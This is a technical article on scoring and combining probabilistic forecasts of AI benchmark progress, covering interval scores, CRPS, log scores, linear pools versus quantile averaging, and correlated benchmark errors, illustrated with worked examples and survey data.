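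Even the honest forecaster should expect some penalties, so a penalty isn't in itself a sign of miscalibration. In this example, penalties make up 27% of the honest forecaster's expected score, compared with 86% of Narrow's score and none of Wide's.

The penalty multiplier has to match the level of the interval. LEAP's experts give quartiles, which bound a 50% interval, so the penalty should be 4 for each point by which the outcome misses the interval. If the penalty were 10, experts would score best by reporting their 10% and 90% quantiles instead of their quartiles.

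### The weighted interval score

The interval score ignores the median and treats every result inside the interval alike. The weighted interval score (WIS) adds the median and any number of further intervals. With a median m and K intervals, Bracher and colleagues define it as

WIS = 1/(K + ½) × [ ½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ ].

*EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls WIS the de facto standard for probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams during the pandemic, used 11 intervals and a median. Narrow and Wide each have only one interval, so K = 1. Narrow's score on Cybench is (½ × 20 + 0.1 × 144) / 1.5 = 16.3.

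Each part of WIS comes from the width, from results above the forecast or from results below it. A scorer can therefore report the three parts separately (rounded here):

| Average over four benchmarks | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.67 | 2.53 |
| Forecast too low | 6.21 | 2.53 |
| Forecast too high | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| WIS | 7.98 | 5.15 |

Wide had no penalties under the interval score, but half of its WIS comes from forecasts that were too low, because its medians were 17 points short on Cybench and 12.6 short on OSWorld. Both forecasters mostly underestimated progress, and Narrow also understated its uncertainty. Bracher and colleagues use the same breakdown to compare two flu models from the 2016–17 season, which averaged scores of 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points. Their intervals were similarly wide, so the difference came mainly from the penalties.

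The weighted interval score (WIS) is in the units of the question, so averaging it across questions about benchmark points and dollars of revenue has the same problem as averaging interval widths.

### CRPS and the log score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the idea to a whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at or above the result y and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, F(x) is the forecast probability that the score will be x or lower. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for that probability, and CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds.

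CRPS is also twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1, which is why WIS with many intervals approximates it. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen leave out the factor of two and so print a formula for half the CRPS, as does *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023). A formula can be checked on a point forecast, whose CRPS should equal its absolute error.

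A third version of the formula separates spread from accuracy:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. E|X − y| is the average distance from the forecast's possible values to the result, and ½ E|X − X′|, which the CRPS subtracts, measures the forecast's spread. Widening a forecast usually increases both terms, so a vaguer forecast does not automatically score better. If the forecast is correct, y behaves like another draw from it, so the expected CRPS is ½ E|X − X′|, which is smaller for sharper forecasts.

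With probability spread evenly between the quantiles and out to 0 and 100, the average CRPS is 14.0 − 6.2 = 7.9 (after rounding) for Narrow and 16.6 − 10.4 = 6.2 for Wide. Narrow's distributions implied an expected score of 6.2 and Wide's implied 10.4, so Narrow scored worse than its distributions implied and Wide scored better.

The log score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the forecast density at the result y. It does not depend on the density at any other value. Gneiting and Raftery cite a proof that, under mild conditions, it is essentially the only proper score with this property. The density at the result is an improper score, as the pressure forecasts showed, but its logarithm is proper because the penalty for a very low density grows without limit.

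### Claimed and realized information

The log score also gives the information score a meaning that results can test. Let f be the forecaster's density and g the reference's. On one question, the forecaster's gain over the reference is the difference between their log scores:

gain = ln f(y) − ln g(y) = ln( f(y) / g(y) )

Someone who believes f expects this gain to average the relative entropy of f with respect to g, which is the mean of this same log ratio under f. The information score is therefore a claim about how far the forecaster will beat the reference. Now suppose the results actually follow some other density p, and write D(p‖g) for the relative entropy of p with respect to g. The expected gain becomes

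D(p‖g) − D(p‖f).

A forecast's information gain is the gain a perfect forecast would have had, minus the distance between the truth and the forecast. The gain is negative if the forecast is further from the truth than the reference is.

The result on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9, and the uniform reference from 0 to 100 has a density of 0.01 per point. Narrow assigned 10% of its probability to scores below 84, so its density at the result was 0.1/84, or 0.119 times the reference's. Its gain was therefore ln 0.119 = −2.13 nats, against a claim of 1.65. Wide assigned 40% to scores between 70 and 82, so its density was 3.33 times the reference's and its gain was 1.20 nats, against a claim of 0.82.

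| Benchmark | Narrow claimed | Narrow gained | Wide claimed | Wide gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.65 | −2.13 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Cybench | 1.11 | −1.13 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| OSWorld | 1.37 | −1.25 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| FrontierMath | 1.54 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Average | 1.42 | −0.55 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

A single question gives little evidence about a forecaster. By Narrow's own probabilities, the SWE-bench Verified forecast had an 80% chance of gaining 2.30 nats, a 10% chance of gaining 0.22 and a 10% chance of losing 2.13. The claimed gain of 1.65 nats is the average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Because a claimed gain averages in the possible misses, a forecaster who hits usually gains more than claimed, as Wide did on every row.

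Over the four questions, Narrow's average score falls 1.97 nats short of the claim. If the questions were independent, that shortfall would be about 2.8 standard errors, while Wide's surplus of 0.29 nats would be less than one standard error. Narrow would have scored higher by submitting the uniform reference.

The size of Narrow's losses depends on the tails of its forecasts, which Narrow never stated. If the forecasts follow normal curves instead, the gain on SWE-bench Verified rises from −2.13 to −0.04, because a normal curve puts much more density just outside the interval. On Cybench, where the miss was larger, the gain falls from −1.13 to −4.7, and the average over the four benchmarks falls from −0.55 to −1.28. Narrow scores worse than the reference either way, but the size of the margin is unreliable.

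### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

With enough questions, a scorer can also split an average score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Arnold and colleagues describe a general method for splitting a score into miscalibration, uncertainty and discrimination. They score the original forecasts, recalibrate them using the results, and score them again. The improvement is the miscalibration. They then score a single constant forecast made from the overall distribution of results. This score is the uncertainty, which depends only on how hard the questions were. The discrimination is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant one.

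In the earlier example of missed release dates, the base rate is 10%, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The forecaster who says 2% on half the questions and 18% on the other half has a discrimination of 0.0064, a miscalibration of zero and a score of 0.0836 if those are the true frequencies. If the event instead happens 10% of the time in both halves, the discrimination is zero, the miscalibration is 0.0064 and the score is 0.0964. Discrimination differs between the two cases even though the forecasts, and therefore their sharpness, are the same.

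*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) shows the same difference with intervals. It repeats the 2007 simulation with 1,000 outcomes and 90% intervals, and adds a forecaster who knows μ but shifts every forecast one unit up or down at random.

| Forecaster | Average width | Interval score | Width after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 4.23 | 3.29 |
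| Randomly shifted | 3.29 | 6.55 | 3.86 |
| Sign-reversed | 3.29 | 14.55 | 4.56 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 5.92 | 4.56 |

The sign-reversed forecaster is as sharp as the ideal and shifted forecasters, but its discrimination is zero, the same as the climatological forecaster's, and its miscalibration is about 8.6.

The zero is partly due to the method. Allen and colleagues recalibrate on the assumption that higher forecasts go with higher results, so they can't reverse the sign to recover the ideal forecasts. They need some assumption of this kind because two forecasts are rarely identical. An older method, by Candille and Talagrand, recalibrates each distinct forecast using only its own results. If every forecast is different, each recalibrated forecast perfectly predicts its single result, and the method counts the entire score as miscalibration.

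Good coverage doesn't guarantee that discrimination exceeds miscalibration. Allen and colleagues tested eight machine-learning methods on 433 cases from a study of Tennessee schoolchildren. All eight had about the right coverage, but most had more miscalibration than discrimination, so they scored worse than a single interval chosen with hindsight and used for every case.

The method typically needs at least 500 cases, far more than a survey with a dozen benchmarks can provide. Asking more people doesn't help much, since the number of results stays the same. For a small survey, splitting WIS into width and penalties is the practical choice, as long as readers don't treat the penalties as a pure measure of miscalibration.

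### CRPS or the log score?

Strictly proper scores differ in how they rank forecasters who are wrong, and the choice affects how much sharpness pays.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compare forecasts that have the right centre and shape but the wrong spread. Under CRPS, overstating the spread by some factor always costs more than understating it by the same factor. It follows from their proof that the ratio of the two costs is the factor itself, so doubling the spread costs twice as much as halving it. The log score usually has the opposite bias, though there are exceptions for some families of distributions. For a normal curve with a true standard deviation of 1, the costs above a perfect forecast are:

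| Stated standard deviation | Extra CRPS | Extra log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.32 |

CRPS therefore tends to give an overconfident forecaster a better score than an equally underconfident one, while the log score tends to do the reverse. Buchweitz and colleagues found this pattern among ten leading entrants in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the log score than under CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. The pressure forecasts show the same pattern. Their 90% intervals reached correct coverage at r = 2.11, but CRPS was best at a lower value, 1.62, and the log score at a higher one, 2.41.

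The log score and WIS can also rank forecasts differently when both miss by a lot. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The log score is slightly better for the lower, wider forecast (9.37 against 9.69) because its tail is heavier. WIS is better for the higher, narrower one (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds needed, planning for the 95% quantile would have provided 128 beds with the narrower forecast and 118 with the wider one.

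An older analysis by Metaculus of its own AI questions shows how this can change how a track record looks. It compared two ways of combining users' forecasts on 88 resolved numerical questions. The Community Prediction was a median that gave more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction weighted users by past performance, then made the result more extreme to correct for expected underconfidence. With each question's range rescaled from 0 to 1, the average CRPS was 0.096 for the Community Prediction, 0.103 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.172 for a uniform forecast. Both beat the uniform forecast, by 44% and 40% respectively, and their scores were nearly the same.

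The Community Prediction had a clearer lead on the site's log score, where higher was better, with 0.969 against the Metaculus Prediction's 0.842. In the comments, a Metaculus researcher said that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and that making it more extreme had added to the problem. On this scale CRPS can't exceed 1, so a forecast that is already badly wrong can't score much worse, but the log score has no such limit. On yes/no questions the Metaculus Prediction was ahead, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207, so the same adjustment may have helped there.

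The researcher thought the log score was more appealing in theory but probably added noise in practice. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's simulations partly support the log score. They compared five forecasters, one of whom knew the true distribution. With a million cases, CRPS and the log score ranked the forecasters the same way. With 1,000 cases, only the log score gave that ranking. When the true distribution was skewed, CRPS put the forecaster who knew it third. The log score is more sensitive to a distribution's shape, which is useful if the shape carries real information but adds noise if it is an artifact of the input tool.

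For AI surveys that collect three quantiles, the interval score or WIS is therefore the better choice, since the log score would mostly measure the scorer's assumptions about the tails. When forecasters submit whole curves, both CRPS and the log score are worth publishing. The log score also suits a mixed set of questions, because a gain over a reference forecast is in nats whatever the question's units, so a scorer can average it over benchmarks, revenue and time horizons. The scorer should set any minimum density before the forecasts come in and apply it to the forecasts themselves. The flu contests instead cut off log scores at −10 afterwards, which made the score improper, as Bracher and colleagues point out.

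### Prizes for rank

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters want to maximize their expected score. A prize for first place gives them a reason to maximize their chance of winning instead. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning".

Suppose ten contestants answer several yes/no questions that all depend on whether a powerful new model comes out before the end of the year, and all ten think the chance is 50%. Nine answer 50% and get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The tenth answers 60% on every question, and so scores 0.16 and wins if the model comes out, or scores 0.36 and comes last if it doesn't. The tenth contestant's expected score is slightly worse, 0.26 instead of 0.25, but the chance of winning is 50% instead of 10%. If others notice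 and answer 70%, the next contestant has to answer 80% to beat them when the model comes out.

A forecaster who reports too narrow an interval can win in the same way. If a rival shares the first forecaster's normal belief but reports an interval half as wide as the honest 25.6 points, the rival's expected interval score is 26% worse. The rival still has a 56% chance of getting the better score on any single question, because most results fall near the centre. Over 12 independent questions, the rival's chance of a better total falls to about 11%. But if one common cause moved all 12 results by the same amount in the same direction, the chance would stay at 56%.

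Correlated outcomes make the problem worse, but Paleka and colleagues cite work by Sempere and Lawsen showing that prizes for rank reward such gambles even when outcomes are uncorrelated. The 2022 winner also tried to avoid answers close to other contestants', since a shared success is worth less. Even if no one gambles on purpose, when a leaderboard compares many language models, the top model is likely to be one whose overconfident forecasts happened to be right.

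An organiser can avoid the incentive by paying each forecaster a fixed sum minus a multiple of a proper score, since anyone who wants to maximize their expected payment then does best by answering honestly. If there has to be a winner, Paleka and colleagues recommend judging forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each. A forecaster who wins one period by gambling on a single model release then has to be lucky again in the next.

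## Judging the spread of a group's forecast

Surveys of AI progress usually publish the panel's median forecast with a range around it. That range can reflect each panelist's uncertainty, disagreement among panelists, or both. The two are easy to confuse. For example, LEAP asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's answer was 18%, and Murphy and colleagues report three ranges around it.

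| Range | How they calculated it | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 30% | Middle half of the experts' medians | Disagreement |
| 9 to 28% | Median of the experts' 25% quantiles to the median of their 75% quantiles | Individual uncertainty, roughly |
| 7.3 to 34.6% | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Both |

The first two ranges are nearly the same only by coincidence. If every expert had given 9, 18 and 28%, the range of medians would shrink to a point, but the 9 to 28% range would not change. If the experts had kept their medians but had each been certain of them, the 9 to 28% range would shrink to a point while the range of medians stayed the same.

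### The variance identity

LEAP's pooled distribution is a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to each value:

F(y) = (F₁(y) + … + Fₙ(y)) / n

Drawing a value from the pool is like picking a forecaster at random and then drawing from that person's distribution. The value's distance from the pool's mean has two parts, its distance from that forecaster's mean and the distance from there to the pool's mean. Squaring and averaging gives

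pooled variance = average individual variance + variance of the individual means.

Suppose two forecasters have means of 50 and 70, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average variance is 25. Each mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 60, so the variance of the means is 100. The pooled forecast has a variance of 125, 80% of which comes from disagreement between the forecasters. Its standard deviation is about 11.2 points, more than twice either forecaster's. If both forecasts are normal, the pooled forecast has two peaks and an 80% interval from 45.8 to 74.2. That interval is 28.4 points wide, compared with 12.8 for each forecaster's own.

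### How LEAP divides the variation

Murphy and colleagues apply this identity to their panel. They use the survey's weights to mix the curves fitted to the experts' quartiles, then split the mixture's variance. Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounts for only 37%.

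The share of the spread that comes from individual uncertainty varies by question. For work hours, this share falls from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, while the pooled standard deviation grows from 5.7 points to 22. For the percentage of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, the share from individual uncertainty rises from 41% for 2027 to 48% for 2040.

These are shares of variance, not of width. If the experts agreed on the mean but kept their individual uncertainty, the pooled standard deviation would fall by only about 30%, to √0.49 = 0.70 of its current value.

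The finding can't be more precise than "roughly half", because the shares also depend on the tails of the fitted curves, which the experts never stated. A Laplace curve has 1.9 times the variance of a normal curve with the same quartiles. If the fitted curves were normal, switching to Laplace curves would raise individual uncertainty from 49% to about 65% of the total without changing any expert's answers.

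### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

The main alternative to the linear pool is to average the forecasters' 10% quantiles, medians and 90% quantiles separately. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub has combined its teams' forecasts this way. For the forecasters at 50 and 70, the quantile average is a normal curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. Its interval is as wide as each of theirs, no matter how far apart their means are.

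Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, consider averaging quantiles a severe mistake. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged interval is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. The example with means of 50 and 70 has a milder version of this problem. Each forecaster gives a 16% chance to a score between 55 and 65, and so does the linear pool, but the quantile average gives it 68%.

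The linear pool and the quantile average have the same mean, but their spreads can differ even when the forecasters agree on the centre. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the linear pool's variance is never below the average individual variance, and that the quantile average's is never above it. Narrow and Wide both gave a median of 60 on OSWorld, with intervals 10 and 40 points wide. The quantile average's interval is 25 points wide and the linear pool's is 37, because most of the probability in the pool's tails comes from Wide's forecast.

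The next table combines their forecasts on all four benchmarks. The linear pool needs whole distributions, so it uses the flat tails out to 0 and 100.

| Benchmark | Quantile average, 80% interval | Linear pool, 80% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77 to 93 | 70.5 to 93.5 | 80.9 |
| Cybench | 50 to 78.5 | 45.8 to 85.0 | 82 |
| OSWorld | 47.5 to 72.5 | 41.3 to 78.1 | 72.6 |
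| FrontierMath | 28 to 54.5 | 22.0 to 62.9 | 40.7 |
| Average width | 24 | 35 | |
| Average interval score | 33 | 35 | |

Both combinations have better interval scores than Wide (38) and Narrow (69.25). The linear pool's intervals contain all four results. The quantile average's intervals miss two, one by only 0.1 points, but they are narrow enough to give it a slightly better score than the linear pool. Four questions are too few to show which method is better.

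Quantile averaging also depends on the scale. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, two lognormal forecasts have medians of 1 and 9 and are equally wide on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the medians gives 5, while the median of the linear pool is 3. Averaging the logarithms of the medians and converting back also gives 3. The linear pool is the same on every scale, but anyone who averages quantiles of revenue or time horizons should take logarithms first.

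Quantile averaging is clearly right for interpolating between one forecaster's predictions for different dates. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 50 at the end of 2026, with a standard deviation of 5, and 70 at the end of 2028, with a standard deviation of 7. Averaging the quantiles gives a forecast for the end of 2027 with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6. Mixing the two distributions would give a standard deviation of 11.7, far more than the forecaster gave for either date. Cooke, who otherwise opposes quantile averaging, recommends it for this purpose.

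### Why pooling calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes a seemingly paradoxical result by Ranjan and Gneiting. If several calibrated forecasters give different forecasts, the linear pool of those forecasts is too spread out to be calibrated.

Suppose a benchmark's gain next year is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts, with variances of 18, 18 and 7. One forecaster knows the first part, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each forecaster's calibrated forecast has a variance of 18 + 7 = 25, or a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between their means has a standard deviation of 6 points, so the variance of the two means averages 9.

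By the identity, the pool's average variance is 25 + 9 = 34, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.8. But the forecasters' errors partly cancel, so the mean squared error of their average forecast is 25 − 9 = 16, a typical error of 4. Disagreement widens the pool and also makes its centre more accurate, so the variance exceeds the mean squared error by 18, twice the disagreement. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a general version of this result for a family of proper scores. In the example, the pool's 80% intervals would contain about 93% of outcomes.

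The quantile average has a standard deviation of 5, so it is also too wide, but by less. Its 80% intervals would contain about 89% of outcomes. The same 2024 paper gives general conditions under which quantile averaging produces a more confident forecast that is still not overconfident.

The linear pool is also wider here whenever the gap between the two forecasters is larger, even though the size of that gap is unrelated to the error of their average. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) prove that, under conditions that include joint normality, disagreement within a linear pool doesn't help predict squared errors.

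The same arithmetic limits how much calibrated forecasters can disagree. Their average squared error equals the squared error of their average forecast plus the variance of their means, so it is at least as large as that variance. If they are calibrated, their average squared error over many questions also equals their average stated variance. Disagreement can therefore supply at most half of a calibrated panel's pooled variance, and it reaches half only if the panel's average forecast is always exactly right. The forecasters at 50 and 70 couldn't both be calibrated if they regularly disagreed by that much, because at least one of them would always be off by 10 points or more.

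The disagreement share is 51% for LEAP's experts, just over this limit, and 63% for the public, well over it. This suggests that both groups are overconfident, even though most of their questions haven't resolved yet. The evidence that the experts are overconfident is weak, because assuming Laplace tails would cut their share to about 35%. The limit also applies to averages over many questions, so a large disagreement on one question doesn't show that a group is overconfident.

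### Tests on real panels

Cooke's 2022 paper compares the two methods on the 49 expert panels that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi used to test performance weights. Both methods give every expert equal weight, so neither can benefit from weights fitted to the answers. The calibration score is the p-value from the Classical Model.

| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Panels with a calibration score below 0.05 | 2 | 28 |
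| Panels with a calibration score below 0.001 | 1 | 15 |
| Average calibration score | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average information score (nats) | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Average product of the two | 0.15 | 0.14 |

A perfectly calibrated method would fall below 0.05 on two or three panels by chance. The linear pool did so on about that many, and performance weights on three. Quantile averaging fell below 0.05 on more than half the panels, often far below.

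Quantile averaging and the linear pool are almost level on average, however, when scored by the Classical Model's product of calibration and information. Quantile averaging had the higher product on about 15 panels, including one on food prices after Brexit (0.89 against 0.03), but its failures were much more extreme. On a panel about oil in Mexico, its calibration score was about two in ten billion, while the linear pool's was 0.88. On another, about IQ and earnings in India, quantile averaging scored 0.45 and the linear pool 0.70. The experts' average information scores were nearly the same on both panels, and Cooke found that neither the size of a panel nor the number of questions was a good predictor of failure, so an organiser can't tell beforehand whether quantile averaging will fail on their panel.

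In Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi's comparison, the linear pool's medians were also closer to the truth than the averages of the experts' medians. Some of this gap may come from the scale on which the medians were averaged, rather than from averaging medians as a method. The averages had enormous errors on a few questions, as one would expect when a few experts' answers are far larger than the rest. Averaging the logarithms of the medians would have reduced these errors.

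The contrary evidence comes from economics. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, used growth and inflation forecasts from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averages outperformed linear pools whether the pools were underconfident or overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites a 2017 study by Busetti that also found quantile averaging did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. Averaging quantiles cancels biases in opposite directions, whereas a linear pool turns them into extra width.

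Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how well calibrated the individual forecasters are. Only 140 of the 530 experts in Cooke's panels had calibration scores above 0.05. A quantile average is about as wide as its members' typical forecast, so it keeps their overconfidence, while the linear pool's extra width offsets some of it. If the members are well calibrated, that extra width makes the pool too wide. Calibration doesn't explain all of the conflict, since Lichtendahl and colleagues found an advantage for quantile averaging even when the linear pool was too narrow.

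*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the linear pool and the quantile average. On a graph of cumulative distributions, a linear pool averages the curves vertically and a quantile average does so horizontally. Angular combining averages them at an angle in between. Under one popular scoring rule, the result never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. Choosing the angle requires past results.

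For an AI panel with no track record, the linear pool is the safer default, because the members may well be overconfident. Quantile averaging is better for a panel whose members have shown good calibration on similar questions. It is also convenient when a survey collects only three quantiles, because the scorer doesn't have to assume a shape for the tails.

### Recalibrating a pool

An organiser with enough past results can keep the linear pool and correct its width. McAndrew and colleagues describe two common methods. A spread-adjusted pool narrows or widens each person's distribution before averaging. A beta-transformed pool averages first, then replaces each cumulative probability F(y) with B(F(y)), where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution whose two parameters are fitted to past forecasts and results.

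With both parameters equal to 2, B(u) = 3u² − 2u³. This maps 0.196 to 0.10 and 0.804 to 0.90, so the pool's 19.6% and 80.4% quantiles become the new 10% and 90% quantiles. In the example with three independent parts, the pool's standard deviation of 5.8 gives an 80% interval about 15 points wide. The transformation narrows it to about 10 points, close to the 10.3 that would match a typical error of 4. Parameters below 1 would widen the pool instead, and unequal parameters would also shift it up or down.

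Recalibration can't recover everything the group knows, because the recalibrated pool is still centred on the average of two half-informed forecasts. Someone who knew both predictable parts would have a typical error of only 2.6.

The correction must also be estimated from comparable questions. Organisers who relied on theory alone would narrow every linear pool, which would be harmful if the members are overconfident. Metaculus' correction for expected underconfidence, for example, backfired on numerical AI questions. A dozen benchmark results from one year are too few to estimate two parameters reliably, especially if a single new model raised most of the scores. Until a panel has a longer record, its organisers should publish the unadjusted pool and treat any recalibrated version as an experiment.

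### Labelling a published spread

The interquartile range of medians on work hours, 9 to 30%, means that a quarter of the experts gave a median of 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more. It doesn't mean that the experts see a 50% chance of a result in that range. Murphy and colleagues warn in their chart captions that such ranges "are not confidence intervals". Treating them as confidence intervals can be misleading. For example, Narrow and Wide gave the same median on OSWorld, so their range of medians has no width, but the result was 12.6 points away.

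The median quartiles, 9% and 28%, are closer to a forecast, and a scorer can treat them as a 50% interval made by taking the median at each quantile. But the gap between them doesn't measure how wide the typical expert's range is. Suppose three people give quartiles of 5% and 10%, 20% and 60%, and 30% and 35%. The median quartiles are 20% and 35%, a gap of 15 points, although two of the three people gave ranges only 5 points wide. To show typical individual uncertainty, a survey report should include the median of the individual widths.

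A true confidence interval shows how precisely a survey measured the group's average answer, and it would get narrower with more respondents even if nobody became more certain. LEAP asked what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The experts' average answer was 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.1 to 23.7%, while the middle half of the answers ran from 10 to 30%.

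A label should state what the range is a range of (people's medians or possible outcomes), how much of it lies between the two ends, and how the organisers combined the forecasts if they did. For the LEAP question, suitable labels would be:

- Disagreement: "Half of the experts gave a median between 9 and 30%."
- Pooled forecast: "The linear pool of the experts' forecasts gives a 50% chance of a result between 7.3 and 34.6%."

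For surveys of AI timelines, Adamczewski recommends publishing both the pooled forecast's range and the range of the experts' individual answers. In one of his examples, the pooled forecast gives an 80% chance of full automation by 2103, while the middle half of the experts' probabilities for that year runs from 25% to 100%. If there is room for only one range, it should be the pooled forecast's, because a range of experts' medians can't be scored against the outcome.

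## Counting how many independent tests correlated benchmarks provide

A strong new model can raise the records on many benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who misses several results may have misjudged only one development. The strength of the evidence against Narrow therefore depends on how correlated the four results are. The table shows how often a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals would contain at most one of the four results, as Narrow's did, or all four, as Wide's did.

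| Relationship between the four results | At most one hit | Four hits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 41% |
| Forecast errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 7% | 49% |
| All hit or all miss | 20% | 80% |

The middle row assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If the four questions always hit or missed together, Narrow's record would be no more surprising than one miss on one question. Correlation also weakens the evidence for Wide, because four hits would count as only one in that case.

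### The common capability factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Each benchmark has a fitted S-shaped curve that converts a model's index value into an expected score. If the index rises faster than forecast, expected scores rise on every benchmark at once. The effect is largest where a benchmark's curve is steep and smallest near its floor and ceiling.

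Several studies have used methods that psychologists developed for intelligence tests to measure how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounts for about half of the variance in the data behind the index. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) has complete scores for 19 models.

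| Study | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 39, before filtering | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 5 | 90% |

All four studies found one dominant factor, but the percentages aren't strictly comparable because the methods differ and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores.

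The factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a decline. Epoch AI also found a second component, though it was barely distinguishable from noise. It separates models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and maths from models with the opposite profile. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models are at one end.

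According to Epoch AI, the dominant factor may reflect one underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or it may reflect developers doing separate work on many abilities at the same time. The benchmark data look similar either way, but a breakthrough in a single underlying ability would surprise forecasters on every benchmark, while a breakthrough in one of many separate abilities need not affect the others. If the abilities are separate, only a change in overall investment or effort would move them all.

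### Correlation of forecast errors

A correlation of 0.73 between benchmark scores doesn't imply the same correlation between forecast errors. Suppose scores on two benchmarks both rise by a steady 20 points a year. Old models do badly on both and new models do well on both, so the scores are highly correlated across models. But a forecaster who knows about the rise already expects it, so any remaining errors come from whatever is peculiar to each benchmark.

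The error on one benchmark can be written as

error = b × s + e.

Here s is the surprise in general capability, meaning the difference between its actual level and the level the forecaster expected. The number b is how far the benchmark moves for each unit of capability, and e is the part of the error that is specific to the benchmark. For two benchmarks with b = 1 and equally variable, unrelated specific parts, the correlation of the errors is

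σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₑ²),

where σₛ and σₑ are the standard deviations of s and e. Suppose σₑ is 5 points. If capability has a standard deviation of 10 points across the models that someone has tested, the scores have a correlation of 100/125 = 0.80. But if the forecaster can predict next year's capability with a standard deviation of 4, the errors have a correlation of only 16/41 = 0.39. A forecaster with better information about coming models would have a smaller σₛ and less correlated errors.

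Zhu tried to remove the known trend by adjusting every score for the model's release date. The leading factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no drop. Counting each base model once, rather than once per setting, increased the drop to 24.1 points. Zhu also cites Kearns's study of an older leaderboard, where adjusting for model size reduced the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

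Even the adjusted figures aren't correlations of forecast errors. Much of the remaining variation is between strong and weak models released at about the same time, but a forecaster of the record only has to predict the strongest. Different models can also hold the records on different benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. A forecaster who underestimated one company's progress in maths could therefore still be right about the coding record.

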